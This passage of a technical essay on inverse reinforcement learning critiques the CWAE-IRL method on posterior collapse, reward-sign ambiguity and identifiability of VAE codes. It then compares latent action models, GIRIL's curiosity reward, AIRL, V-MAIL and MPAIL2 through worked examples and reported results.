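The prior p(r) is Gaussian, and the calculations below take it to be the standard normal distribution. Kusari writes that the KL term did not converge in practice and became very large with small samples, and therefore replaces it with a penalty from *Wasserstein Auto-Encoders* by Tolstikhin, Bousquet and colleagues (2017). This penalty, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the codes r_1, ..., r_n for a batch of transitions with n samples z_1, ..., z_n from the prior. With squared error for the reconstruction, the loss to minimise is

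```
loss = average squared error of the predicted s'  +  λ · MMD²

MMD² = average k(r_i, r_j) + average k(z_i, z_j) − 2 · average k(r_i, z_j)
```

The kernel k measures how similar two numbers are. A common choice is exp(−(x − y)²/2), which is 1 when x = y and close to 0 when x and y are far apart. When the codes and the prior samples have the same distribution, the three averages agree and the penalty is zero, apart from sampling error. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

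Kusari compares the encoder to backward inference, because it goes from the expert's transitions to a reward, and the decoder to forward inference, because it goes from a state, an action and a reward to the next state. The second comparison is doubtful. In the forward problem, the reward determines the Q-values, the Q-values determine the action, and the action determines the next state. The reward therefore affects the next state only through the action, which the decoder already has. In an MDP, P(s' | s, a) is the same for every reward function.

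Debes and Tuytelaars (2026), in *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments*, use nearly the same kind of network for a different purpose. Their conditional VAE models the environment and is trained on data that include the rewards. The decoder outputs both the next state and the reward, and the hidden code is a noise variable that accounts for whatever the state and action leave uncertain.

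### The two tests

Kusari tested CWAE-IRL on two simulated tasks. The first, objectworld, is a 10 by 10 grid with objects in random places. Each object has an inner and an outer colour, each either red or green. The agent can step in four directions or stay put, and 30% of the time it moves in a different, random direction. A cell is worth +1 if it lies within three cells of an object with a red outer colour and within two cells of one with a green outer colour. It is worth −1 if only the first condition holds, and 0 otherwise. Inner colours do not affect the reward. The algorithms receive expert trajectories of 16 steps and four features per cell: the distances to the nearest object with each inner and outer colour.

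Kusari compared the rewards recovered by CWAE-IRL with those from Bayesian IRL, maximum entropy IRL and deep maximum entropy IRL, which replaces the weighted sum of features with a neural network. Kusari judged from coloured maps of the grid that CWAE-IRL recovered the true reward, the deep method overestimated it in several places, and the other two failed completely. The failure of ordinary maximum entropy IRL is not surprising, since no weighted sum of four distances can reproduce a reward with such thresholds.

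The paper doesn't report the number of trajectories, results from repeated runs, or a numerical error for any of the maps. Kusari did not train a policy on the recovered reward to see how that policy would behave. The encoder outputs a number for each transition, but the maps show one number per cell, and the paper doesn't explain the conversion.

Kusari credits the Gaussian prior with giving CWAE-IRL the best reward scale of the four methods. But the prior's standard deviation of 1 already roughly matches the scale of the true rewards, which are −1, 0 and +1. If the true rewards had been −10, 0 and +10, the same prior would have pulled the estimates to the wrong scale.

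In the second task, a controller has to swing a pendulum up and balance it with as little force as possible. The true reward is

```
R = −( θ² + 0.1 · (angular velocity)² + 0.001 · (force)² )
```

where θ is the angle from upright in radians. Kusari trained a controller by reinforcement learning for 50,000 episodes, then trained CWAE-IRL on 25 of its trajectories and predicted the rewards in 5 others. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps. The paper plots the predicted reward minus the true one at each step, smoothed, and reports that the mean error stays around 0, which Kusari takes as evidence that the method recovers the correct reward in most states.

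A model that predicted 0 for every transition would also pass this test, because its mean error would be near 0 for most of an episode. Once the expert has the pendulum balanced, nearly all rewards are close to 0, which is also the mean of the prior. For example, a pendulum that is 0.1 radians from upright, moving at 0.1 radians per second under a force of 0.4, earns −0.011 per step, while one hanging straight down at rest earns −9.87. Positive and negative errors also cancel in the mean. A comparison with a constant prediction, or a correlation between predicted and true rewards, would have been more informative, but Kusari reports neither.

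Nobody seems to have published a replication of these tests or a direct follow-up. The case for CWAE-IRL therefore rests on the two experiments and on the loss function, which we can analyse without running more experiments.

### The expert's preference is missing from the loss

In the first section, an observer used the likelihood of the expert's actions, and three switches out of A raised the probability that B gives the reward from 0.5 to 0.953. Suppose the observer instead uses the likelihood of the next state, given the state and the action. After "switch" in A, the next state is B with probability 1, whichever state gives the reward, so the posterior stays at 0.5 however many switches the observer sees.

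CWAE-IRL uses this second likelihood. Its objective, in the version with the KL term, is an average over the recorded state-action pairs:

```
objective = Σ_s Σ_a  D(s) · π(a | s) · J(s, a)

J(s, a)   = Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) · ( ELBO for the transition s, a, s' )
```

D(s) is the share of records that start in s. The expert's policy π affects only the weight of each pair (s, a) in the average, while J(s, a) depends on the environment and the two networks. If the networks are flexible enough to fit each pair separately, the best J(s, a) is the same for any weights, as long as the pair occurs. The optimal codes are therefore the same for an expert who wants to be in B and switches out of A 73.1% of the time as for one who wants to be in A and switches 26.9% of the time.

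This is also why the method is so cheap: it never works out how a candidate reward would change the expert's choices.

### When the next state is certain

In the original two-state example, s and a determine s' completely, so a decoder can predict s' perfectly without using r. The reconstruction term is then log 1 = 0, its maximum, and only the KL term remains. Any information in the code makes the KL term positive without improving the reconstruction. For example, a code with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6 has a KL term of 0.511.

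The best encoder outputs the prior for every transition, so the estimated reward is 0 in both A and B. Ng and Russell had to add preferences to their linear program to avoid this solution. Here, zero reward is the unique optimum, even though a Boltzmann-rational expert's choices are evidence against it.

Researchers call this outcome posterior collapse. In *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023) prove that the posterior of a latent variable equals its prior if and only if the likelihood of the data is the same for every value of the variable. Bayes' rule makes the posterior proportional to p(z) p(x | z). If p(x | z) doesn't vary with z, it cancels and leaves p(z). Conversely, the posterior can equal p(z) only if p(x | z) is constant in z. Collapse can therefore happen in classical models with exact inference, although it is often blamed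 on neural networks or poor optimisation.

Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with a two-valued label and a very flexible decoder, fitted to data from two well-separated clusters. In one best-fitting solution, the label identifies the cluster. In another, the decoder produces both clusters by itself and the label has no effect. Their remedy is a decoder in which different codes always lead to different distributions over the data. This would not help in the two-state example, because the decoder would have to predict different next states for different rewards, and in the real environment "switch" in A always leads to B.

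The MMD penalty changes the problem because it applies to the codes as a group. Tolstikhin and colleagues point out that the average KL term of a VAE is the sum of the pooled codes' divergence from the prior and the mutual information between the data and the codes, which is how much information a code carries about its transition. Their penalty keeps only a version of the first term, so each code can carry any amount of information about its transition, provided that all the codes together look like draws from the prior.

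Suppose the Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 2 makes many one-step demonstrations, half starting in A and half in B. The encoder gives half of the transitions Gaussian codes with mean 0.8 and the other half Gaussian codes with mean −0.8, all with standard deviation 0.6. The pooled codes then have mean 0 and variance 1. With the kernel above, the MMD² between them and the prior is only 0.003. In a batch of 100 transitions, the sampling error in MMD² has a standard deviation of about 0.008, so these codes would be barely distinguishable from the prior during training.

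There are several ways to choose which half gets the high codes:

| Transitions with high codes | What the code would mean as a reward | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Those that start in B | Being in B pays | Switch in A, stay in B |
| Those that start in A | Being in A pays | Stay in A, switch in B |
| Those with "stay" | Staying pays | Always stay |
| Those with "switch" | Switching pays | Always switch |

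Each choice covers exactly half of the demonstrations, so all four have the same penalty, and all four reconstruct the next state perfectly. The loss is therefore the same for the true reward in the first row and its opposite in the second. Used as rewards, the four codes together lead to every deterministic policy in this MDP.

Strictly, none of the four is optimal for an encoder restricted to Gaussian codes. With a finite number of different transitions, such an encoder can match the prior exactly only by collapsing, which lowers the penalty from 0.003 to 0. An encoder that could output any distribution could reach 0 without collapsing, for example by drawing codes from the upper half of the bell curve for transitions that start in B and from the lower half for those that start in A, or the other way round.

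A reward and its negative give the same loss in any trained CWAE-IRL network, not only in this small example. If we reverse the signs of the weights that produce the encoder's mean and of the weights through which r enters the decoder, every code changes sign and the decoder undoes the change. The predictions stay the same, and so does the penalty (in either version), because the standard normal distribution is symmetric around 0. Networks normally start from random weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative, so about half of all training runs should produce a reward with the wrong sign unless something outside the loss fixes the sign, and Kusari describes nothing that would.

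### When the next state is uncertain

A code becomes useful to the decoder when the state and action leave something open. Suppose that "switch" now fails 20% of the time, leaving the agent where it was. Represent A by 0 and B by 1. After "switch" in A, a decoder without a code minimises its squared error by predicting the average, 0.8. The expected error is

```
0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.16
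```

If the code records whether the switch worked, the error falls to 0. The encoder can do this without increasing the MMD by using the upper 80% of the bell curve for successful switches and the lower 20% for slips. The average code is then 0.35 for a success and −1.40 for a slip. If the encoder instead uses the lower 80% for successes and the upper 20% for slips, the averages become −0.35 and 1.40, and the loss is the same.

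If this code is interpreted as a reward, the first version penalises the expert for bad luck and the second rewards the expert for it. The true reward for a step spent in A is 0 in both cases. The expert chose the same action both times, so the difference between the codes can't reflect a difference in what the expert wanted. An encoder that output the true reward of the current state would score worse, because the decoder couldn't tell from this reward whether the switch worked, so the error would stay at 0.16.

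If the reward were given for arriving in B, the code could match it, because a successful switch out of A always ends in B. But the code would match it only by copying the next state, and with its sign flipped, the code would also match a reward for arriving in A.

The KL term penalizes recording a slip by the amount of information recorded, which is 0.50 nats for an event with probabilities of 80% and 20%. If the decoder is a Gaussian with a fixed variance v, knowing about the slip improves its log-likelihood by 0.16/(2v) on average, so the code improves the objective only if v is below about 0.16. A decoder that outputs probabilities doesn't need the code. It can assign 80% to B and 20% to A, which is the best possible prediction, and the posterior collapses as before.

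In objectworld, 30% of moves go in a random direction, so a code useful to the decoder would record that direction. The pendulum's motion is deterministic, so the decoder does not need a code. A fully collapsed model would predict a reward of 0 at every step, and its mean error would be close to 0 once the pendulum was upright, as in Kusari's plot.

### Identifiability of VAE codes

CWAE-IRL faces a general difficulty with VAEs. Fitting a VAE makes the model's distribution over the observed data match the real one, but does not ensure that the latent variable matches the real hidden cause.

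In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove that when a model has two or more independent latent variables, the real ones can't be identified from observations alone. The variables can always be mixed by a one-to-one function that leaves their joint distribution unchanged but makes every new variable depend on all of the old ones. A decoder that first undoes the mixing produces exactly the same data. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. Random seeds and settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the good models without the true labels.

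The theorem doesn't cover CWAE-IRL, whose code has only one dimension. There is less freedom to transform a one-dimensional code, because the only continuous one-to-one functions that preserve a standard normal distribution are z and −z. But changing a reward's sign turns the best policy into the worst. The decoder also receives s and a, so a flexible network can use different signs for different state-action pairs.

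There are also positive results. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, prove that a VAE whose prior is the same for every data point is never identifiable, and then give conditions under which a VAE with a different kind of prior is. The main ones are:

- The prior p(z | u) depends on an additional observed variable u, such as a time period or a class label, and the latent variables are independent of each other given u.
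- The decoder is injective, meaning that different values of z lead to different data (before noise).
- The prior changes enough between the values of u. For one Gaussian latent variable whose mean and variance both change, three suitable values are sufficient.

With unlimited data, the model then recovers the true latent variables up to a linear mixing and a rescaling of each variable. Further conditions reduce the mixing to a reordering. In a simulation with five latent variables and 40 time segments, the recovered variables had an average correlation of over 0.95 with the true ones, while an ordinary VAE and two variants failed to recover them. The theorem applies only to continuous data. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed it for discrete data too, but withdrew that part after finding an error in the proof.

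CWAE-IRL could use s and a as u, but its prior doesn't depend on them. Its decoder doesn't have to be injective, and in a deterministic environment an accurate decoder can't be. The decoder also receives s and a directly, whereas in the theorem u affects the data only through z. A redesigned model could meet all these conditions, and the theorem would then guarantee that it recovers the variable that, together with s and a, generated s'. That variable is the environment's randomness, such as the slip, so the code would record the slips more reliably but still wouldn't be the reward.

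### What latent action models learn from pairs of frames

Robotics researchers have studied codes of this kind in much more detail than IRL researchers. A latent action model learns from videos without recorded actions. Its encoder takes two successive frames and outputs a code, and its decoder predicts the second frame from the first frame and the code. Researchers hope the code will represent the action. This is easier than CWAE-IRL's task in one respect, because the action does influence the next frame. *Intrinsic Reward Driven Imitation Learning via Generative Model* (Yu, Lyu and Tsang, 2020) also uses the code to represent the action.

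Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025) worked out what such a code contains in a simplified, linear case. In *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, the next observation is the current one plus the effect of the action plus noise:

```
o' = o + X a + noise
```

The encoder and decoder are also linear. If the action and the noise don't depend on the current observation, training the model is equivalent to principal component analysis (PCA) of X a + noise. PCA finds the directions in which data vary most, so the code stores the largest changes between frames, whatever caused them. If there is no noise and the code has at least as many dimensions as the action, the code contains all the information about the action, even though the model never receives actions as input.

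They then simulated a scene in which other agents also cause changes. When these changes had half the standard deviation of the agent's own effects, the code captured the agent's actions first. When they had twice the standard deviation, the code captured the other agents' changes first, and no code size excluded them.

The same analysis applies to CWAE-IRL, except that its decoder receives the action a and can compute X a by itself. Only the noise is left for the code, so the code stores the largest noise components. In the linear version of CWAE-IRL, the code therefore can't be about the agent, although it can be in a latent action model.

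Zhang and colleagues also studied demonstrations in which the action depends on the observation, as an expert's actions do. They split the policy into a part determined by the observation and a random part. The decoder can predict the effect of the deterministic part from the first frame, so the code only needs to carry the random part. In their simulations, the more deterministic the policy was, the less the code revealed about the action. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which the policy is fully deterministic and the decoder ignores the code. For example, the optimal two-state expert always ends up in B, so the decoder can predict B without the code. This makes it harder to infer a reward from the code, because the code captures the expert's deviations and leaves out its reliable behaviour, which is the best evidence of what it wants.

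Pairs of observations may not even be enough to separate actions from chance. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) gives a short counterexample. Suppose a state is followed by outcome 1 half the time and by outcome 2 half the time. The agent may be choosing equally often between two actions, each of which always leads to a different outcome. Or each action may lead to its usual outcome 75% of the time and to the other one 25% of the time, with both actions still equally common. Both explanations produce the same frequencies, so no amount of data on this state can distinguish them.

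Positive results need extra assumptions, and even then they recover the action only up to a relabelling. *World Action Verifier* (2026) restates one such result by Lachapelle, in which the code determines the action but the labels are arbitrary. In the two-state example, code 1 might mean "stay" and code 2 "switch", or the reverse. A few labelled examples are enough to translate the codes into actions. A few known rewards could fix the sign of a reward code in the same way, but only if the code already contained the reward.

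Experiments on real videos show similar effects. *Flowing With Purpose* (2026) notes that latent actions in practice capture everything that moves in a scene, including the camera and the background. In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain why. If something unrelated to the agent changes between two frames, the change appears only in the second frame, which the decoder doesn't have, so the information has to reach the decoder through the code. They prove that in the linear model, with noise of this kind in every direction, every code that minimises the reconstruction error contains some of the noise.

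They also tested this on an existing latent action model, using recordings of a robot arm and edited copies in which a different robot made the same movement. They gave the encoder a first frame with the original robot and a second frame with the replacement, then gave the decoder the original first frame and the code. The decoder drew something close to the replacement robot, whereas a code that represented only the movement would have led it to draw the original robot in its new position. Compared with the model's normal predictions, the squared error was roughly five times as high when measured against the original robot's next frame and about 1.5 times as high when measured against the replacement's.

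Lee and colleagues analyse several remedies. One is to train the encoder on image features that respond less to the background. Another is to have the decoder predict a frame using a code from a different view of the same movement, so the code has to contain what the two views share. A third is to predict recorded actions from the code. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, action labels for 1% of the data were enough to make the code represent the action despite strong noise from other agents.

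The third remedy works because the decoder has to predict the action from the code. CWAE-IRL has labels for all of its actions but uses them only as inputs. Making the action a decoder target instead would include the expert's choices in the likelihood, but the decoder would then need a way to map a reward to a choice.

### Could the code still be a reward in practice?

These derivations assume flexible networks and an exact optimum, and real training has neither. Locatello and colleagues also note that their theorem rules out only a method that works for every possible data set. Real data have structure, so a model with suitable built-in preferences may still find the right variables. A defender of CWAE-IRL could cite the objectworld maps as an example.

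This has a plausible explanation. The networks in objectworld seem to have received only the four distances to the coloured objects, without the agent's position on the grid. The same distances can occur in different places, so s and a don't fully determine the next distances even when the move succeeds. The code has to supply the missing information, so it will carry some information about how close the agent has come to each kind of object. The true reward depends on two of these distances. Small networks with dropout, which randomly disables units during training, also tend to learn smooth functions, and a smooth function of the relevant distances may well resemble the reward on a map.

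But the other two distances, to the inner colours, don't affect the reward, and the squared error weights all four equally. The code will mainly capture the distances that are hardest to predict, which could be relevant to the reward in one grid and irrelevant in another. The mechanism doesn't fix the sign either. As Locatello and colleagues stress, a model's built-in biases have to match the data set, and a bias towards smooth codes doesn't ensure that the code is high where the expert wants to be.

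A second reply is that the demonstrations come only from an expert. Experts seek out good states, so the mix of states in the records contains information about the reward even if the loss ignores individual choices. The MMD penalty does depend on this mix. In a long record of the original two-state example, the Boltzmann-rational expert spends 73.1% of its time in B. A code that separates the two states and matches the prior exactly can then average 0.45 in B and −1.23 in A, but it can equally well average −0.45 in B and 1.23 in A. The expert's preference for B makes the codes for A more extreme, because the rarer transitions must fill one tail of the bell curve, but it doesn't determine which tail.

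Kusari presents a related property as an advantage. Deep maximum entropy IRL tended to assign negative rewards to cells that the expert rarely visited, whereas CWAE-IRL generalised to them. If the expert could easily have reached those cells but didn't, that is evidence that their reward is low, and deep maximum entropy IRL uses it. CWAE-IRL may be more accurate where the expert had no occasion to visit a cell, but its loss doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

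As a control, one could train CWAE-IRL on an agent that moves at random on the same grid, which would help to settle where the objectworld maps come from. This agent has no preferences, so if its transitions led to a similar map, the expert's preferences could not be the explanation. Repeating the original experiment with 20 different random seeds would show how often the map's sign is reversed.

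## What if the hidden code stands for the action or the state?

In CWAE-IRL, the code is meant to represent the reward but also has to help predict the next state. Other methods avoid this mismatch by using the code to represent the action or the state. They need a separate source for the reward, and that source determines whether the reward reflects what the expert wants.

### GIRIL: a code for the action

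Yu and colleagues designed GIRIL (generative intrinsic reward driven imitation learning) for Atari games. Its encoder receives s and s' and outputs a code z for the action that led from one to the other. Its decoder predicts s' from s and z. The two networks maximise

```
E_q[ log p(s' | s, z) ]  −  KL( q(z | s, s') || p(z | s) )  −  α · KL( q(a | s, s') || π_E(a | s) )
```

where q(a | s, s') is the code converted into action probabilities and π_E is the expert's policy. The first two terms are the ELBO of a conditional VAE with s as side information. The third, weighted by α, pulls the code towards the expert's action.

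The third term differs from CWAE-IRL, which uses the recorded actions only as inputs. But the term doesn't tie the code to the expert's preferences. In the two-state example, when B follows A, the action must have been "switch", whichever state the expert prefers. The encoder only has to identify the action, which doesn't require information about why the expert chose it.

The code is not the reward either. GIRIL's reward is the decoder's prediction error:

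```
action input = w · (true action) + (1 − w) · (encoder's action)
reward       = λ · ‖ predicted s' − actual s' ‖²
```

The constant λ sets the scale, and the weight w, between 0 and 1, blends the action the agent took with the one the encoder infers. Yu and colleagues call this weight β, but it is unrelated to the β of a Boltzmann-rational expert.

GIRIL trains in two stages. The encoder and decoder first learn from the demonstrations alone. They are then frozen, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains an agent on the resulting reward. GIRIL therefore solves the forward problem only once.

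The test games were Space Invaders, Beam Rider, Breakout, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Kung Fu Master, with demonstrations that ended when the expert lost its first life. On Q\*bert, the GIRIL agent scored 42,705.7 points on average, against 13,441.5 for the expert. At best, its score was about five times that of the demonstration. Extra training may explain part of this, since the expert was a PPO agent trained for 10 million steps and the imitator trained for 50 million. With five times the training, an agent might overtake the expert under any reward that roughly follows the game score.

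Yu and colleagues also varied the blending weight, w. Using only the true action (w = 1) worked best on Breakout, Q\*bert and Seaquest, and mixing in the encoder's action helped on the other three games. At w = 1 the encoder isn't used to calculate the reward, though it may have helped to train the decoder. So on half of the games, the best reward needed only a prediction of the next state from the current state and the true action.

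### Is the prediction error what the expert wants?

Represent A by 0 and B by 1, and train GIRIL's decoder on the optimal two-state expert, who switches in A and stays in B. Every recorded transition ends in B, so the decoder can fit the data perfectly by always predicting B. With λ = 1, the rewards are then

```
A, switch → B     0      the expert does this
B, stay   → B     0      the expert does this
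A, stay   → A     1      the expert never does this
B, switch → A     1      the expert never does this
```

An agent that maximises this reward stays in A and switches out of B, the opposite of what the expert does. A decoder would produce a reward of 0 everywhere if it guessed the two missing transitions correctly, or if it were trained on plenty of data from a Boltzmann-rational expert, who makes all four transitions.

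Random outcomes can themselves produce reward. If "switch" fails 20% of the time and "stay" always works, even the best prediction has an expected squared error of 0.16 for each attempt to switch, compared with 0 for staying. The agent then gets the most reward by always trying to switch, whichever state it is in.

Prediction error is a familiar reward in reinforcement learning, known as curiosity. It encourages an agent to explore by rewarding whatever its model can't yet predict. Yu and colleagues regard this exploration as an advantage and argue that their reward also captures the demonstrator's intention. As a baseline, they trained an existing curiosity module on the same demonstrations and used its prediction error as the reward. GIRIL outperformed it, which they attribute to a better model of the game's dynamics, though such a model need not capture the expert's preferences any better.

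Curiosity can produce good scores on Atari without any expert. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on 48 Atari games with curiosity as their only reward. The agents outscored random play in 70% to 75% of the games, depending on which image features the model had to predict. In Breakout, each destroyed brick makes the pattern less familiar, while running out of lives restores the original wall, which the agent can easily predict. A curious agent therefore keeps the ball in play and collects points as a by-product.

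Burda and colleagues suggest that novelty and score often go together because game designers reward players for reaching new things. But in Pong, the agents learned to prolong rallies instead of winning points, and in some games curiosity did worse than random play. In a 3D maze, Burda and colleagues added a television that switched to a random channel when the agent pressed a button. Learning slowed drastically because the agent could get unpredictable pictures without looking for the exit.

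They also hid the end of each episode from their agents, because it reveals part of the true reward. In Breakout and some other games, an agent can get a high score when its only reward is +1 for every step it stays alive. GIRIL's reward is a squared error, so it is never negative. If its agent learns from episodes that end at death, and nothing shifts the rewards downwards, the agent gains reward by surviving, regardless of what the decoder has learned.

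GIRIL's decoder predicts raw pixels, and Burda and colleagues found that curiosity based on pixel prediction worked badly in every environment, which suggests that GIRIL's demonstrations matter. They may help because a demonstration that ends with the first lost life mostly covers the early part of a game. The decoder then predicts that part well and later parts badly, so the agent earns more reward by getting further than the demonstration did. The decoder is also fixed, so the agent can keep collecting the same reward for the same badly predicted transition. In Burda and colleagues' study, the model kept learning and its prediction errors shrank.

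This incentive suits games in which progress brings the agent to new scenery. It would also reward a driving agent for leaving the road, because expert drivers rarely do. To measure how much the expert contributes, one could train the decoder on random play and compare the scores.

### Paying for familiar behaviour

The opposite rule pays for low error. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Encoding Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use an autoencoder that compresses and reconstructs state-action pairs, and set

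```
reward = 1 / ( 1 + reconstruction error )
```

Suppose the autoencoder exactly reproduces the optimal two-state expert's two state-action pairs, switching in A and staying in B, and has an error of 1 on the other two. The expert's pairs then give a reward of 1 per step and the others give 0.5, so the expert's policy is the best one.

An autoencoder might also reconstruct pairs that the expert avoids, so Zhang and colleagues train it against the learner. Each round adjusts the autoencoder to increase the average reward of the expert's pairs relative to the learner's, then improves the learner's policy on the new reward. Earlier methods use a classifier instead, but Zhang and colleagues argue that a classifier can rely on trivial differences. If the expert's cart always moves at speed 2 and the learner's at 1.9, a classifier can separate the two perfectly and give the learner a low reward,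 even if the learner balances its pole just as well. An autoencoder that outputs 2 for both has a squared error of only 0.01 on the learner's speed, so the reward is still 0.99.

On six simulated robots, the method reached 92% of the expert's score on average, compared with 83% for a version with a classifier. When Zhang and colleagues added noise to the demonstrations, it reached 81%, compared with 54% for the best alternative. Replacing the ordinary autoencoder with a variational one reduced the improvement over the best alternative from about 11% to 7.6% with clean data, and from about 51% to 42.1% with noisy data. The method's advantage therefore doesn't depend on a probabilistic latent variable or on anyone interpreting the code.

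This reward is closer to the expert's behaviour than GIRIL's, but it favours whatever resembles that behaviour. If an expert driver always takes the same road out of habit, the pairs along that road earn a high reward, just like the pairs that matter to the driver.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Training a reward against a learner also causes a problem at the end of training. In the usual form, the learner gets more reward for state-action pairs that the discriminator, a classifier like VLB-IRL's, attributes to the expert. Once the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every pair. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) notes that such a discriminator can't serve as a reward for training a new policy from scratch.

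Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by building the learner's policy π into the discriminator:

```
D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / ( exp f(s, a) + π(a | s) )

learner's reward = log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)
```

The learner's action probabilities are available, so only f needs to be learned. Training alternates between fitting D to distinguish expert data from learner data and improving the learner on the new reward, which amounts to maximising f plus the policy's entropy. When the learner matches the expert, D is still 0.5 everywhere, but this now requires exp f(s, a) = π(a | s). So f becomes the logarithm of the expert's policy, which for a maximum entropy expert is the advantage of each action.

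For the Boltzmann-rational two-state expert with β = 2, this gives

```
f(A, switch) = f(B, stay)   = log 0.731 = −0.313
f(A, stay)   = f(B, switch) = log 0.269 = −1.313
```

As the first section explained, the logarithm of the expert's policy is a valid reward as long as the dynamics stay the same. But in the rewired version of the example, f still gives a higher reward for "switch" in A, so the agent gets stuck there, as the cloned policy did.

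To separate the goal from the dynamics, Fu and colleagues restrict f to the form

```
f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γ h(s') − h(s)
```

The terms with h have the form of potential shaping, and the reward g can depend only on the current state. In the two-state example, staying in A and switching to B differ only in the next state, so 0.5 × (h(B) − h(A)) must equal −0.313 + 1.313 = 1, which gives h(B) − h(A) = 2. Both transitions into B have f = −0.313, so g(B) − g(A) must equal h(B) − h(A), which is 2. This is the true reward difference of 1 multiplied by β = 2. An agent that uses g in the rewired environment goes to B.

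Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant, and h the expert's value function up to a constant. The proof assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, that actions have certain outcomes and that the environment links its states closely enough. (Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, directly or through a chain of such links.)

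They tested whether the reward still worked when the environment changed. In one task, an agent learned from demonstrations that went around a wall on the left, then had to reach the same goal with the opening on the right. Only the state-only version did so consistently. In another, a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs. With the state-only reward, it learned to crawl forward on the other two and scored 130.3. Training on the true reward gave a score of 315.5, while a policy copied from the undamaged robot scored −58.8 and didn't move forward.

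Restricting the reward to states lowers performance when nothing changes. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the state-only version scored 891.9, while a version whose reward could also depend on the action scored 1,839.8. Unlike the code in CWAE-IRL, though, f has to account for the expert's choices of action, so it contains evidence about what the expert wants.

### V-MAIL: a code for the state

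With camera images, a discriminator can easily latch on to irrelevant details, and practising in the real environment is slow. Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models*, use a latent variable to deal with both. In their method, V-MAIL, the code z_t is a compact description of the state at time t, and training maximises an ELBO for a sequence of images x_t:

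```
E_q[ Σ_t  log p(x_t | z_t)  −  KL( q(z_t | x_t, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) || T(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) ) ]
```

The decoder reconstructs each image from its code. The prior T predicts the next code using only the previous code and action, and the KL term penalises the difference between this prediction and the encoder's estimate. T therefore becomes a model of the dynamics, in which the learner can practise without acting in the real environment.

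The ELBO contains no term for the expert's preferences. V-MAIL infers them separately, using a discriminator D that compares the expert's codes z and actions a with those from the learner's simulated rollouts. The learner's reward is log D(z, a). Because the discriminator has the standard form, this reward also becomes uninformative once the learner matches the expert.

V-MAIL came close to expert performance on four of five simulated visual tasks with about ten demonstrations each. On the fifth, in which a robot hand rotates two balls, it was the only method to make any progress. A version that used the codes but practised in the real environment needed more data, so the latent model seems to help both by providing the codes and by replacing the environment during practice.

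Rafailov and colleagues also gave the method ten demonstrations of a new task and no further access to the environment. The table shows the results as a percentage of the expert's return.

| Method | Walking | Rotating a valve |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 26.8% | 8.3% |
| Policy from the most similar earlier task | 21.3% | 5.6% |
| V-MAIL | 92.7% | 97.9% |

The first section described a reward that carries over when the dynamics change. V-MAIL instead keeps the dynamics model and learns a new discriminator from the new demonstrations, which works because the dynamics are the same in both tasks.

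### MPAIL2: learning on real robots

Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, apply this approach to real robot arms. The expert data for their method, MPAIL2, are camera and joint-sensor recordings of 10 to 15 demonstrations, without the expert's actions. An encoder turns each observation into a code z, and a dynamics model predicts the codes of the next few steps from the robot's actions. MPAIL2 learns by comparing the predicted codes with the codes of the observations that follow. It has no decoder, so it is not a VAE.

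The reward r(z, z') is a separate network, trained to maximise

```
average r over the demonstrations − average r over the robot's own transitions − penalty
```

In the two-state example, suppose the expert always arrives in B, the robot arrives in B half the time, and r depends only on the state of arrival. The first two terms then come to r(B) − (r(A) + r(B))/2 = (r(B) − r(A))/2, so training raises the reward for B relative to A. The penalty keeps the slope of r close to 1, which prevents the difference from growing without limit. It also makes the size of the reward a poor measure of how strongly the expert prefers B.

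MPAIL2 computes the robot's average from all the robot's past transitions, so the reward network keeps learning from early failures what to avoid. If the average covered only the robot's latest behaviour, the difference would disappear once the robot always reached B. The robot chooses actions by simulating many action sequences in its dynamics model, scoring them with the reward and a learned value function, and favouring the best.

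Han and colleagues trained each method from scratch three times per task and tested it in 50 trials. "Best" is the most successful saved version and "last" is the final one.

| Task | MPAIL2, best | MPAIL2, last | No planner, best | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 100% | 62% | 64% | 94% |
| Picking up and placing a block | 82% | 68% | 16% | 12% |
| Putting a mug on a plate | 55% | 35% | 4% | 34% |
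| Pushing a block, table camera only | 63% | 59% | 29% | 26% |

MPAIL2 learned to pick up and place the block in under 40 minutes without the expert's actions, which behaviour cloning had. After a few episodes, it learned to try again when it missed a grasp. A reinforcement learning method that used demonstrations and a reward supplied by the researchers never succeeded on the real robots. It had reached 60% in a simulated pushing task with exact positions instead of images, so it probably failed on the robots because of the images and the short training time.

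Han and colleagues chose each "best" version after measuring its success, so the "best" figures are optimistic, as VLB-IRL's scores probably were. On block pushing, the last version did much worse than behaviour cloning. Success rates depend on the planner, the value function and the dynamics model as well as the reward. Removing the planner alone cut the best result for picking and placing from 82% to 16%, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the reward is wrong.

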